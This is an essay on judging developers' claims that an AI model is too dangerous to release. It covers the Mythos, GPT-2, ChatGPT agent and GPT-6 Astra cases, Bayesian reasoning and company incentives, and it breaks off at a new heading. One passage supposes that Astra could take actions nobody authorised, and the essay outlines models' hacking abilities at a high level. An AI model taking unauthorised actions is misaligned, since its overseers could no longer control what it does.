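# Judging claims that an AI model is extremely dangerous

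## What a claim of extreme danger says

Companies that develop AI models sometimes make danger claims, announcing that a new model could cause severe harm if it were available to everyone. The developer usually withholds the model or some of its abilities, along with part of the evidence, so others have to judge the claim without full access to either. In the most fully documented case, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

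Anthropic gave computer security as its reason. The company said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

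Anthropic's warning about Mythos alarmed some people. German banks consulted the authorities about the risks, and the Bank of England said that AI risk testing had intensified, as Scientific American reported in *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. In *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’*, Small (2026) also reported that critics called the warning a marketing ploy. The AI critic Gary Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but acknowledged in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that he had not been able to try it.

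A claim that an AI model is extremely dangerous combines several statements, and a person may accept some and doubt others. For example, Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the Mythos announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", but he also said in the interview that every defender should take Mythos seriously.

### The chain of statements inside a danger claim

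Taken apart, a claim that a model is too dangerous to release comes to roughly this:

- The model scores well on tests of a dangerous skill.
- It performs as well in real conditions.
- It does much better than the tools and models people already have.
- People who want to do harm could use it for that, and would.
- The harm would be severe.
- Withholding the model reduces the harm.

Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had early access to Mythos and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025. That is good independent evidence about test performance, but AISI acknowledged that the model had faced almost no defences during testing. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared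 this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The result doesn't show how Mythos would fare against a network with working protections and staff who watch for intruders.

As evidence about real conditions, Anthropic reported flaws in software that people actually run. A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, and it is a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit often takes much more work, and even when an exploit works on a test machine, more is still needed to attack a company successfully. Anthropic reported both zero-days and exploits, which is stronger evidence than a test score would be.

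Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. One of Anthropic's examples is directly relevant. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Still, the fair comparison is with the best alternative an attacker has, including earlier AI models used by skilled people. Swire said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same". If they are right, its scores could be as high as Anthropic says and its marginal risk still modest.

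The statement about people needs evidence on who would use the model and how much it would help them. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more successful people are at a harmful task with a model's help than a comparison group without it. An expert may get no uplift from a model that greatly helps a beginner. Motive is harder to measure, and people making early claims hardly tried to measure it. When OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses that OpenAI could "imagine", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published samples of the model's writing but no cases of anyone misusing it.

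A model could also cause harm without a malicious user. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described two ways its model GPT-6 Astra could severely damage computer systems. Attackers could use it, or the model could itself take actions that nobody had authorised. The second does not depend on whether criminals want the model or can get it.

When judging severity, it helps to separate the worst case from the expected one. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it acknowledged that the figure is hard to estimate. That figure covers all cybercrime, not the amount Mythos would add. Martin called the model "a big deal" that was "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world", and Swire expected far less harm than the worst-case scenarios suggest.

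The remedy is to withhold the model, and developers themselves have made modest claims for it. Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In 2019 OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit their number at first and give others time to discuss the implications, and it later released the full model. On both accounts, withholding delays the spread, which helps if defenders use the time to fix things. It does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

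Some arithmetic shows how much the chain matters. Suppose an outsider gives each of the six statements an 80% chance of being true, provided that the ones above it are true. The first five together amount to "this model is dangerous", and their joint chance is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, about 33%. For all six it is about 26%. The 80% is invented, and the route through unauthorised actions by the model would add to the total. But six statements that each look likely can make a whole that is more likely false than true. (A one-in-three chance of severe harm would still be an excellent reason for caution.)

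Claims of safety have the same structure. A low score on a hacking test doesn't prove that a model is harmless, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability and a determined attacker may try harder. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as "the model achieves X% on a benchmark", from normative ones, such as "the model is safe enough". The paper is about safety claims, but the same distinction applies between a score and the claim that a model is "too dangerous to release".

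### Four kinds of claim

Danger claims also differ in what the speaker commits to. Much of the difference depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer sets in its own policy. Reaching one triggers stronger safeguards against misuse of the model, such as refusals, filters and access limits.

In some claims, the developer reports **a demonstrated ability**, something specific that the model has done. The claim about Mythos Preview is of this kind, though it is easy to misclassify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a published report on its abilities, tests and risks, explains in a footnote that the decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy sets Anthropic's thresholds, so no threshold obliged the company to withhold the model. Anthropic withheld it largely because of what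 it had seen the model do to software.

The claim in the same document is narrow. Anthropic judged, "with substantial uncertainty", that catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released Mythos to everyone. Three days after the announcement, Small quoted the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who warned that the model could enable biological and chemical weapons and "novel weapons we can’t even envision". A test of Anthropic's claim should exclude this warning, because it is Yampolskiy's and the company's published assessment points the other way.

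A developer may claim that a model has **crossed a threshold** it defined earlier. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI made this claim about Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

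Fixing a definition in advance makes it harder to change the standard later, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets it. OpenAI described expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Those results are impressive, but they cover only two kinds of target, and the definition requires "many". OpenAI also relied on other tests and its own judgement to conclude that Astra met the definition.

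Three and a half weeks earlier, on 7 August, OpenAI had made a weaker claim about the same model. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after preliminary tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical abilities. OpenAI had made a similar claim in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the product as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, but stated that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. A claim like this describes what the developer knows, so it can be true even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

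**A warning from staff or unnamed sources about a model that outsiders have not seen.** In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. People who give such warnings may know a great deal, but they provide no system card, threshold or test result, so outsiders can check very little beyond their credibility.

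GPT-2 fits the first kind only halfway. OpenAI had shown that the model could write fluent text, and the danger was conjecture.

The five best-known cases also differ in what the companies actually kept back:

| Date | Who, about which model | What they said | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | People could use it to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale | The full model, its dataset and training code; a much smaller version came out |
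| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" biological and chemical risk, as a precaution | Answers to certain requests; the product itself came out |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws | The model, except from chosen organisations; details of most of the flaws |
| 7 August and 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | First "cannot rule out" the Critical level, then meets it | Its advanced cybersecurity abilities, at first, from all but a small group of testers |
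| 24 November 2026 | Unnamed sources, through Mills | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI may be too unsafe to release | The models, any test results and the sources' names |

Unlike the other models discussed here, ChatGPT agent was available to the public from the start. It is therefore not an example of a model too dangerous to release, though people sometimes cite it as one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safeguards included refusals and expert review of suspicious requests.

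### Why outsiders cannot simply check

It can be hard to check a danger claim by trying the model. Only chosen organisations could use Mythos Preview, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Even a publicly released product may lack the ability in dispute. OpenAI noted that its published exploit results for Astra came from the access it gives to approved defenders, "not the default production configuration". A customer who asks the ordinary product to break into a browser and is refused learns something about the safeguards but little about the underlying model.

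Publishing the evidence for a claim of extreme danger can itself be dangerous. Scientific American reported that 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, and that Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of them. A full list would have let sceptics check the claim, but it would also have shown attackers which flaws they could exploit. Similarly, a convincing demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon might include instructions for making one.

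The information developers do publish is hard to compare. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies have largely defined the thresholds themselves, that their safety frameworks differ in scope, categories and methods, and that the methods are often ambiguous. OpenAI's "Critical" therefore can't be reliably translated into another company's terms. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the Mythos case as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, but they were still dissatisfied with it. Although there were public reports and independent evaluations, key sections of the risk report remained redacted and third parties could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

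Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that the model had already seen the answers. It built a new set of 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better on them than the company's previous model. From the 100% score alone, outsiders could not have told whether Astra was skilled or had memorized the answers. Scores can be too low because of weak elicitation, when testers do too little to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. OpenAI warned in the ChatGPT agent system card that its results were a lower bound, and that more prompting or further training might draw out abilities its testers had not seen. An outsider who reads a single percentage in a system card usually cannot tell which error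 is larger, and so cannot tell whether the true figure is higher or lower.

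## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

Anyone who hears a claim that an AI model is dangerous starts with some idea of how likely it is, and then has to decide how far the evidence should change that idea. A popular rule is that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in the late 1970s when he applied it to levitation, alien visitors and other supposed wonders. The rule is roughly right, but it doesn't specify what makes a claim extraordinary or how much evidence is enough.

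### From Hume to Sagan

The idea that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is much older than that wording. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how a sensible person should respond to a report that a dead man had come back to life. Hume would compare two possibilities, that the event happened or that the witness was lying or mistaken, and reject whichever would be the greater miracle. On this test, testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be even stranger for the testimony to be false.

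Hume applied the same reasoning to reports that are merely odd. He thought that the more unusual a reported fact is, the weaker testimony for it becomes, and that listeners should be even more wary of witnesses who have "an interest in what they affirm". He gave the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had only seen water in a hot country, so Hume thought he was right to demand strong testimony. The reports were true, which shows that someone can follow the rule correctly and still believe something false for a while.

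Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) turned this reasoning into calculation. Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs, because error or deceit by the witness becomes the more likely explanation. We wouldn't believe a man who told us he had thrown a hundred dice and they had all landed on the same face, but Laplace thought we should accept it if we had seen it ourselves, checked the circumstances carefully and asked other people who were there.

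Religious writers and believers in ghosts, as well as sceptics, have argued that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) traces versions of the slogan back to 1824, when a Christian critic used one against the Quakers. In 1911 a believer in spirit photography wrote that "extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" and presented photographic plates as his evidence for ghosts. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi gave the idea its modern form in a letter of 1975. He compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air, and said that scientists rightly ask the second witness for more evidence. Sagan's version appeared in the Washington Post on 16 December 1977, according to a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*,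 and then in his book *Broca's Brain* in 1979.

### The rule in numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes the principle exact. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely the claim was before the evidence arrived, and the posterior odds are how likely it is afterwards. A probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "likelihood" an unfortunate term because it refers to how well a claim predicts the evidence, not how likely the claim is.

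Yudkowsky gives the example of a medical test. One person is ill for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of illness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, so a positive result is three times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or about a 43% chance of illness, so a person who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy.

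The same arithmetic works for a danger claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider gives a 5% chance that a new model is as dangerous as its developer says, and thinks the developer would be three times as likely to announce this if it were true as if it were false. The announcement moves the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. An independent evaluator then tests the model and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds are now 30:19, or about 61%. A second outsider who sees the same evidence but started at 30% ends up at 93%.

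| | Before any evidence | After the announcement (ratio 3) | After the independent test (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More doubtful outsider | 5% | 14% | 61% |
| Less doubtful outsider | 30% | 56% | 93% |

Both outsiders treated the evidence the same way, so their disagreement comes entirely from their different starting odds. The evidence multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the less doubtful outsider's odds stay about eight times as high. They would come close to agreeing only if more good evidence pushed them both towards certainty. Another independent test with a ratio of 10 would take them to 94% and 99%.

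On this account, evidence is extraordinary enough when its likelihood ratio is large enough to overcome the prior odds against the claim. To become 95% sure, the outsider who started at 5% needs evidence with a combined ratio of 361, while the one who started at 30% needs about 44.

The evidence needed to support an extraordinary claim can look quite ordinary. The philosopher Victor Reppert considers a report that a particular person has won a lottery. The win was very unlikely beforehand, but so was a false report naming that person. Suppose a witness says that ball 475813 was drawn from Laplace's urn of a million numbered balls, and that such witnesses are wrong one time in a hundred. If a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers, the chance of a false report naming this ball is about one in a hundred million. The report is therefore 99% likely to be true, even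 though the chance of drawing that ball was one in a million.

The result is very different if the witness wants to announce a particular ball. If there is a prize for the highest number and half of all false reports name it, then by Laplace's calculation a report that the highest ball came out is true only about one time in 5,000, even though the witness is wrong no more often than before. A danger claim is usually more like a report of the highest ball than a report of ball 475813, since a company may have reasons to want its new model to seem the most powerful yet. It therefore helps to ask how often people make such a claim when it is false.

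A ratio also applies only to a particular statement. A high score on a hacking test might be ten times as likely if the model has real hacking skill as if it has none. But plenty of models could score well without ever causing severe harm, so the same score might be only twice as likely if the model is extremely dangerous as if it isn't. With a ratio of 2 instead of 10, the more doubtful outsider would have moved from 14% to 24%, not 61%.

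### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying ratios is correct only when each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Laplace gives an example with two witnesses who both say that number 2 came out of an urn holding a hundred numbers. One tells the truth nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If they have not conspired, the chance that they are both wrong is 1 in 2,080, because two liars would have had to pick the same wrong number by luck. If they agreed beforehand on which number to name when lying, the chance is 1 in 22.

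Tests of an AI model can overlap like this without anyone intending it. If two tests share tasks, and the model saw the answers to those tasks during training, it will pass both for the same bad reason. Anyone who knew the first result could then have predicted the second, whether or not the model is dangerous, so the second test's ratio is close to 1. The outsider at 61% should stay near 61%. Treating the second test's ratio as 10 would wrongly raise the figure to 94%. Similarly, twenty news articles that repeat one announcement provide no more evidence than the announcement itself.

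Pieces of evidence usually overlap only in part, so nobody can calculate the right ratio exactly. It helps to look for pieces that could be wrong for different reasons. A high score on a test with leaked answers is weak evidence that a model can find a flaw nobody knew about. If the model reports such a flaw and the program's maker confirms it, leaked test answers can't explain the result.

### Is a danger claim extraordinary?

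A claim is surprising when it is far from what past experience would lead people to expect. For AI hacking skill, that experience includes measurements. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete on its own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024.

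A trend like this can supply a prior probability. Suppose a developer says that its new model can handle tasks four times as long as the best model could seven months earlier. AISI's November estimate, that task length doubles every 8 months, would lead us to expect 1.8-fold growth over that period. Its February estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, would lead us to expect 2.8-fold growth. The claim looks extraordinary compared with the November estimate, but only somewhat high compared with the February one.

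Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either estimate had led AISI to expect. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks AISI rated at eight hours or more. At one doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, longer than the whole period AISI had used to estimate that trend. The comparison is rough, because six tasks are very few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time. Still, an outsider who relied on the trend in April 2026 had good reason to be surprised by what Anthropic said about Mythos.

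Mythos looks much less remarkable on another measure. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and AISI used METR's results to calculate how quickly that length doubles. The doubling time is 4.2 months without Mythos and 4.0 months with it. If Mythos had been far ahead of the other models on METR's tasks, we would expect a bigger change. This is only weak evidence that Mythos was on trend, because one model can't move such an estimate very far. When AISI left out any one of the earlier models from its own calculation, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Still, Mythos seems to have been surprisingly good at hacking and close to what people should have expected at programming, so whether the claim about it was extraordinary depends on the skill in question.

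The baseline for judging these claims is uncertain. AISI's estimate of the doubling time nearly halved in three months, and it doesn't know whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 are a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can hardly measure how far beyond that the newest models could go.

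A fair prior uses only what people knew before the claim. For Mythos, that means AISI's February estimate. The 4.0-month figure already includes Mythos, so using it to judge how surprising Mythos was would count the model's results twice. By the time OpenAI made its claims about GPT-6 Astra in August and September, two models from two companies had already beaten the old trend, so it was much less surprising that a third might too.

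All of this concerns skill on tests, which is only the first step in showing that a model is dangerous. An outsider might reasonably think a new model is 80% likely to be better at hacking than any earlier model and 5% likely to cause a disaster.

### Objections to the principle

Critics complain that "extraordinary" has no fixed meaning. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan never defined it. Truzzi defined it as "unexpected", but whether a claim is unexpected depends mostly on who hears it. Deming thinks this vagueness lets people dismiss whatever they don't like. In 2007 some geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. They cited iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fires in sediment of the right age. A year later two critics called this an "extraordinary claim" and demanded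 "extraordinary evidence".

Deming proposes a much stricter definition, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations, made under the same conditions, contradict it. It would be extraordinary to claim that a stone floats in the air, but not that people can build a flying machine, because a falling stone has no engine or wings. Under this definition, almost no danger claim about a new AI model is extraordinary, since nobody has tested that exact model before.

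Deming says that in experiments on cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, changing even one detail of the apparatus means that earlier failures no longer count, and a single success puts the balance at "one-to-zero in favor". This goes too far, because it ignores how often people report exciting results that turn out to be false. It also doesn't fit the view of Hume, whom Deming credits with the definition. Hume wrote that frost "may be denominated extraordinary" to people in a hot country, though they had never seen water in a cold one, and he thought they should have "pretty strong testimony" before believing in it.

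Putting a number on the prior is a better way to deal with the vagueness. The number is still a judgement, but other people can see it, dispute it and check whether the conclusion depends on it. If a claim ends up likely whether one starts at 5% or at 30%, the choice between them hardly matters.

Some people object to the other half of the slogan and say that ordinary evidence is enough. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* calculates that every breath we take contains about one molecule from Julius Caesar's last breath, using only the size of the atmosphere and some textbook chemistry. Under Bayes' rule, this ordinary evidence is enough for such a startling conclusion. The measurements would be very unlikely if the conclusion were false, so the likelihood ratio is enormous.

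Deming's larger worry is that the slogan protects settled opinion, and it can. But Sagan also believed that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", and he organised scientific conferences on UFOs and other fringe ideas. His standard was for believing a claim, not for investigating it. As long as the prior is above zero, enough good evidence will overcome it. Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, recast Hume's argument in Bayesian terms and found that the mathematics does not support Hume's claim that no testimony can establish a miracle. The mathematics also doesn't support someone who says that no evidence could persuade them that an AI model is dangerous.

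Settled opinion can also make strange claims look normal. Laplace was pained that Racine and Pascal, both great seventeenth-century thinkers, believed a holy thorn had cured a girl's diseased eye, and he explained that miracles did not yet seem improbable to people of their time. The same could happen to people who already expect AI to become catastrophically dangerous soon. A danger claim will seem ordinary to them, and they need to defend their prior as much as the sceptics do.

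The hardest objection is that rare harms leave no track record from which to work out a prior. The absence of AI catastrophes does not prove safety. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened n times in a row, the chance that it will happen again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If we apply this to model releases, then after 10 releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe would be 1 in 12. It would take 48 such releases to bring the chance down to 2%.

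Those figures are not literal estimates, because the rule starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, which makes catastrophes look far too probable. It also treats all releases as alike, although newer models tend to be more capable. Laplace himself said that a person who understands why the sun rises can be far surer of tomorrow's sunrise than the rule allows. But the exercise does show that a short record without a catastrophe rules out very little. In Hume's example, the people of Sumatra had always seen liquid water, but they could not learn from this what happens to water in a Moscow winter. A more useful prior comes from breaking the harm into steps that do have a record, such as how quickly companies fix known flaws and how often criminals take up new tools.

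### Believing and acting

People can doubt a claim and still act on it, as Peter Swire advised in the case of Mythos. Laplace advised weighing each possible benefit and loss by its probability. By this rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avoid. For example, a precaution that costs $1 and would avoid a loss of $50 is worth taking if the probability is above 2%.

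By that standard, the outsider who gave the danger claim a 5% probability should have taken the precaution before the developer announced anything. At 14%, the precaution is worth almost seven times its cost, even though the outsider doesn't think the claim more likely true than false until the independent test comes in. A precaution can be justified at a probability far below the one needed to believe the claim.

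The threshold depends on how much of the loss the precaution would avoid. If withholding a model only delays the harm and so prevents a fifth of it, the loss avoided falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises to 10%. Withholding also does harm, for example by keeping defenders from using the model to find flaws. A step that costs 20 and avoids the whole loss of 50 would need a probability above 40%. Cheap steps that are useful anyway are justified even if the claim is very unlikely to be true. AISI urges organisations to invest in basic security now, which would be sensible even if Mythos had been a disappointment.

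The threshold has a reason to be somewhat lower for the very worst harms. Laplace, following Daniel Bernoulli, noted that a loss hurts more when it takes a large share of what a person has. On Bernoulli's rule, someone with 100 francs who stakes 50 on a fair coin toss is as badly off as if they had only 87. Likewise, a country that might lose a large part of what it has should be willing to pay more for protection than the simple ratio suggests.

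The argument for precaution fails when the size of the loss comes only from the person making the claim. If the loss is 50,000 instead of 50, the probability needed to justify the precaution drops from 2% to 0.002%, and few people could honestly say that a frightening story is less likely than that. Anyone could then justify any precaution by describing a bigger disaster. Laplace dealt with an old version of this problem in an argument of Pascal's, where witnesses promise infinitely many happy lives to everyone who follows a certain rule, so the rule seems worth following however weak the evidence is.

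Laplace replied that a witness who lies has every reason to promise as much as possible, so a larger promise makes the testimony less credible. The calculation is the same as for the highest ball in the urn. If witnesses speak falsely one time in a hundred, and half of their false reports name the largest possible prize, then the prize multiplied by its probability never exceeds 200, however large the prize is. Claims of danger should be treated with the same caution. The estimate of the loss should come from a source other than the claim, such as records of past attacks. The probability should be supported by evidence, because hardly anyone can tell a chance of 0.1% from one of 0.001% by judgement alone.

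A tiny chance of disaster can also be a reason to release a model as well as a reason to withhold it. If a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a model causes a disaster counts against release, so should a similar chance that withholding it leaves open a flaw that attackers later exploit with another model count in favor. And if alarming claims always led to action regardless of the evidence, more people would make them, and we would learn less from hearing one.

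### Claims of safety

The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a model is safe. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer reports that its tests found nothing. Suppose also that safe models always pass these tests, but so do six in ten dangerous ones. The clean result is only 1.7 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so the chance of danger falls from 30% to about 20%. To get it below the 2% threshold, the tests would have to miss fewer than one in 21 dangerous models. Someone who started at a 5% chance of danger could accept tests that miss almost four in ten.

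Some tests understate a model's ability by design. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In other experiments it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks that results would still improve with more. A developer therefore can't use a score from the limited test to prove that a model couldn't carry out a serious attack.

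The trend can also make a safety claim surprising. After Mythos and GPT-5.5, a company that said its newest and largest model was a poor hacker would be going against recent experience, and outsiders should ask it for strong evidence.

Truzzi argued in 1987 that sceptics who call a claim false, rather than unproven, take on a burden of proof themselves. Critics who dismiss a danger claim as "just marketing" are in this position. A company may want publicity and also have a dangerous model, so evidence of the motive isn't enough. The critic needs evidence that would be more probable if the model were harmless than if it were dangerous. Gary Marcus did not take on this burden, because he offered his doubts about Mythos only as a bet.

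## What a developer's word is worth

An outsider should give less weight to a developer's warning that its model is extremely dangerous if developers would often say the same about a harmless model. How often they would depends on what they gain and lose by giving such warnings.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

An alarming announcement attracts attention and may attract money. In late May, about seven weeks after it announced Mythos, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to impress investors that spring, though they had plenty of other reasons to be impressed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts the company's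 revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

Developers may also want to shape regulation, and a company that convinces lawmakers that AI is dangerous may get to help write the rules. Anthropic drafted a bill, which leaked, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it would have overridden a great deal of state law. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also reports a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He counted the company's stance on SB 53, a California AI safety law that binds Anthropic, among the things it had done to its own disadvantage.

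A developer might also call a model too dangerous to release because that sounds better than admitting that it can't supply everyone or that the model isn't ready.

On the other hand, a company that admits its model is dangerous may have to delay selling it, and may find it harder to plead ignorance in court if something goes wrong. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also warned that a serious incident with any developer's model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

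These motives probably vary in strength over time. Calling an unreleased model dangerous upsets few customers, but saying it about a product that businesses already depend on could be very expensive. So we might expect developers to exaggerate the danger of their next model and play down the danger of their current one.

In its published assessment of Mythos, Anthropic rated the risk from new biological weapons as low and said the improvements it could identify in the model were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". A company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to write either statement, so both are mild evidence that Anthropic was trying to describe the model accurately.

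### The charges against Anthropic

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, made the most direct accusation. She told Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language" that hid the evidence needed to check its claims. She pointed to omissions from the announcement, such as the rate of false alarms. She said the vagueness raised the question of whether Anthropic was seeking more investment. She also thought it served the company's "safety first" image, because Anthropic could present the lack of a public release as a public service. Anthropic did not answer Mashable's repeated questions about these concerns.

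Other experts accepted part of the charge. Tal Kollender, who runs the security firm Remedio, called the announcement "brilliant corporate theater" but thought Mythos did automate the search for flaws on a new scale. Howie Xu, an executive at the technology company Gen, said the release was both responsible and self-serving, and that Anthropic's intent seemed mostly genuine.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that little had changed. He pointed out that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 zero-days. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. He is right that the skill was not new. But the scores also mean that Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, which could matter a lot to someone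 who needs many steps to succeed in a row.

Newport also cited several people who said that small, cheap models could find the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Two of them were the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the security researcher Stanislav Fort. A reader commented under the essay that the chief executive was only quoting Fort's experiment, which gave the small models a much easier task. If the chief executive was only quoting Fort, Newport counted one piece of evidence twice.

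Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic was building excitement for an unfinished model before its share sale. Defenders answered that companies rarely try to win business customers by telling them a product could be extremely dangerous. Amodei had faced a more general version of this accusation before Mythos existed. He said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people could already verify some of the company's warnings, while others would "depend on the future".

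Another plausible explanation was that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reported in the autumn that the company was struggling to secure the computing power it needed and had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips. This is indirect evidence, because the article appeared six months after the announcement and doesn't connect the shortage to Mythos. A shortage would explain why Anthropic had few customers for the model, but not why it chose companies that maintain critical software and restricted them to security work, when it could have charged more or limited everyone's use. The shortage may have contributed to the decision, but nobody has shown that it was the real reason.

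None of these motives would make the claim false. Kollender and Xu, who commented on Mythos, had interests too, since both work for companies that sell security products, but that alone is not a reason to reject their views.

A motive affects how much a statement is worth as evidence. Suppose a disinterested expert would call a model extremely dangerous 50% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 10. A company that gains from alarm might say it 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 3, so its word is weaker evidence but still evidence. Newport advised readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. Discounting them that much implies a ratio close to 1, which would be right only if Anthropic were about as likely to make the announcement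 about a harmless model as about a dangerous one.

### What costless statements can convey

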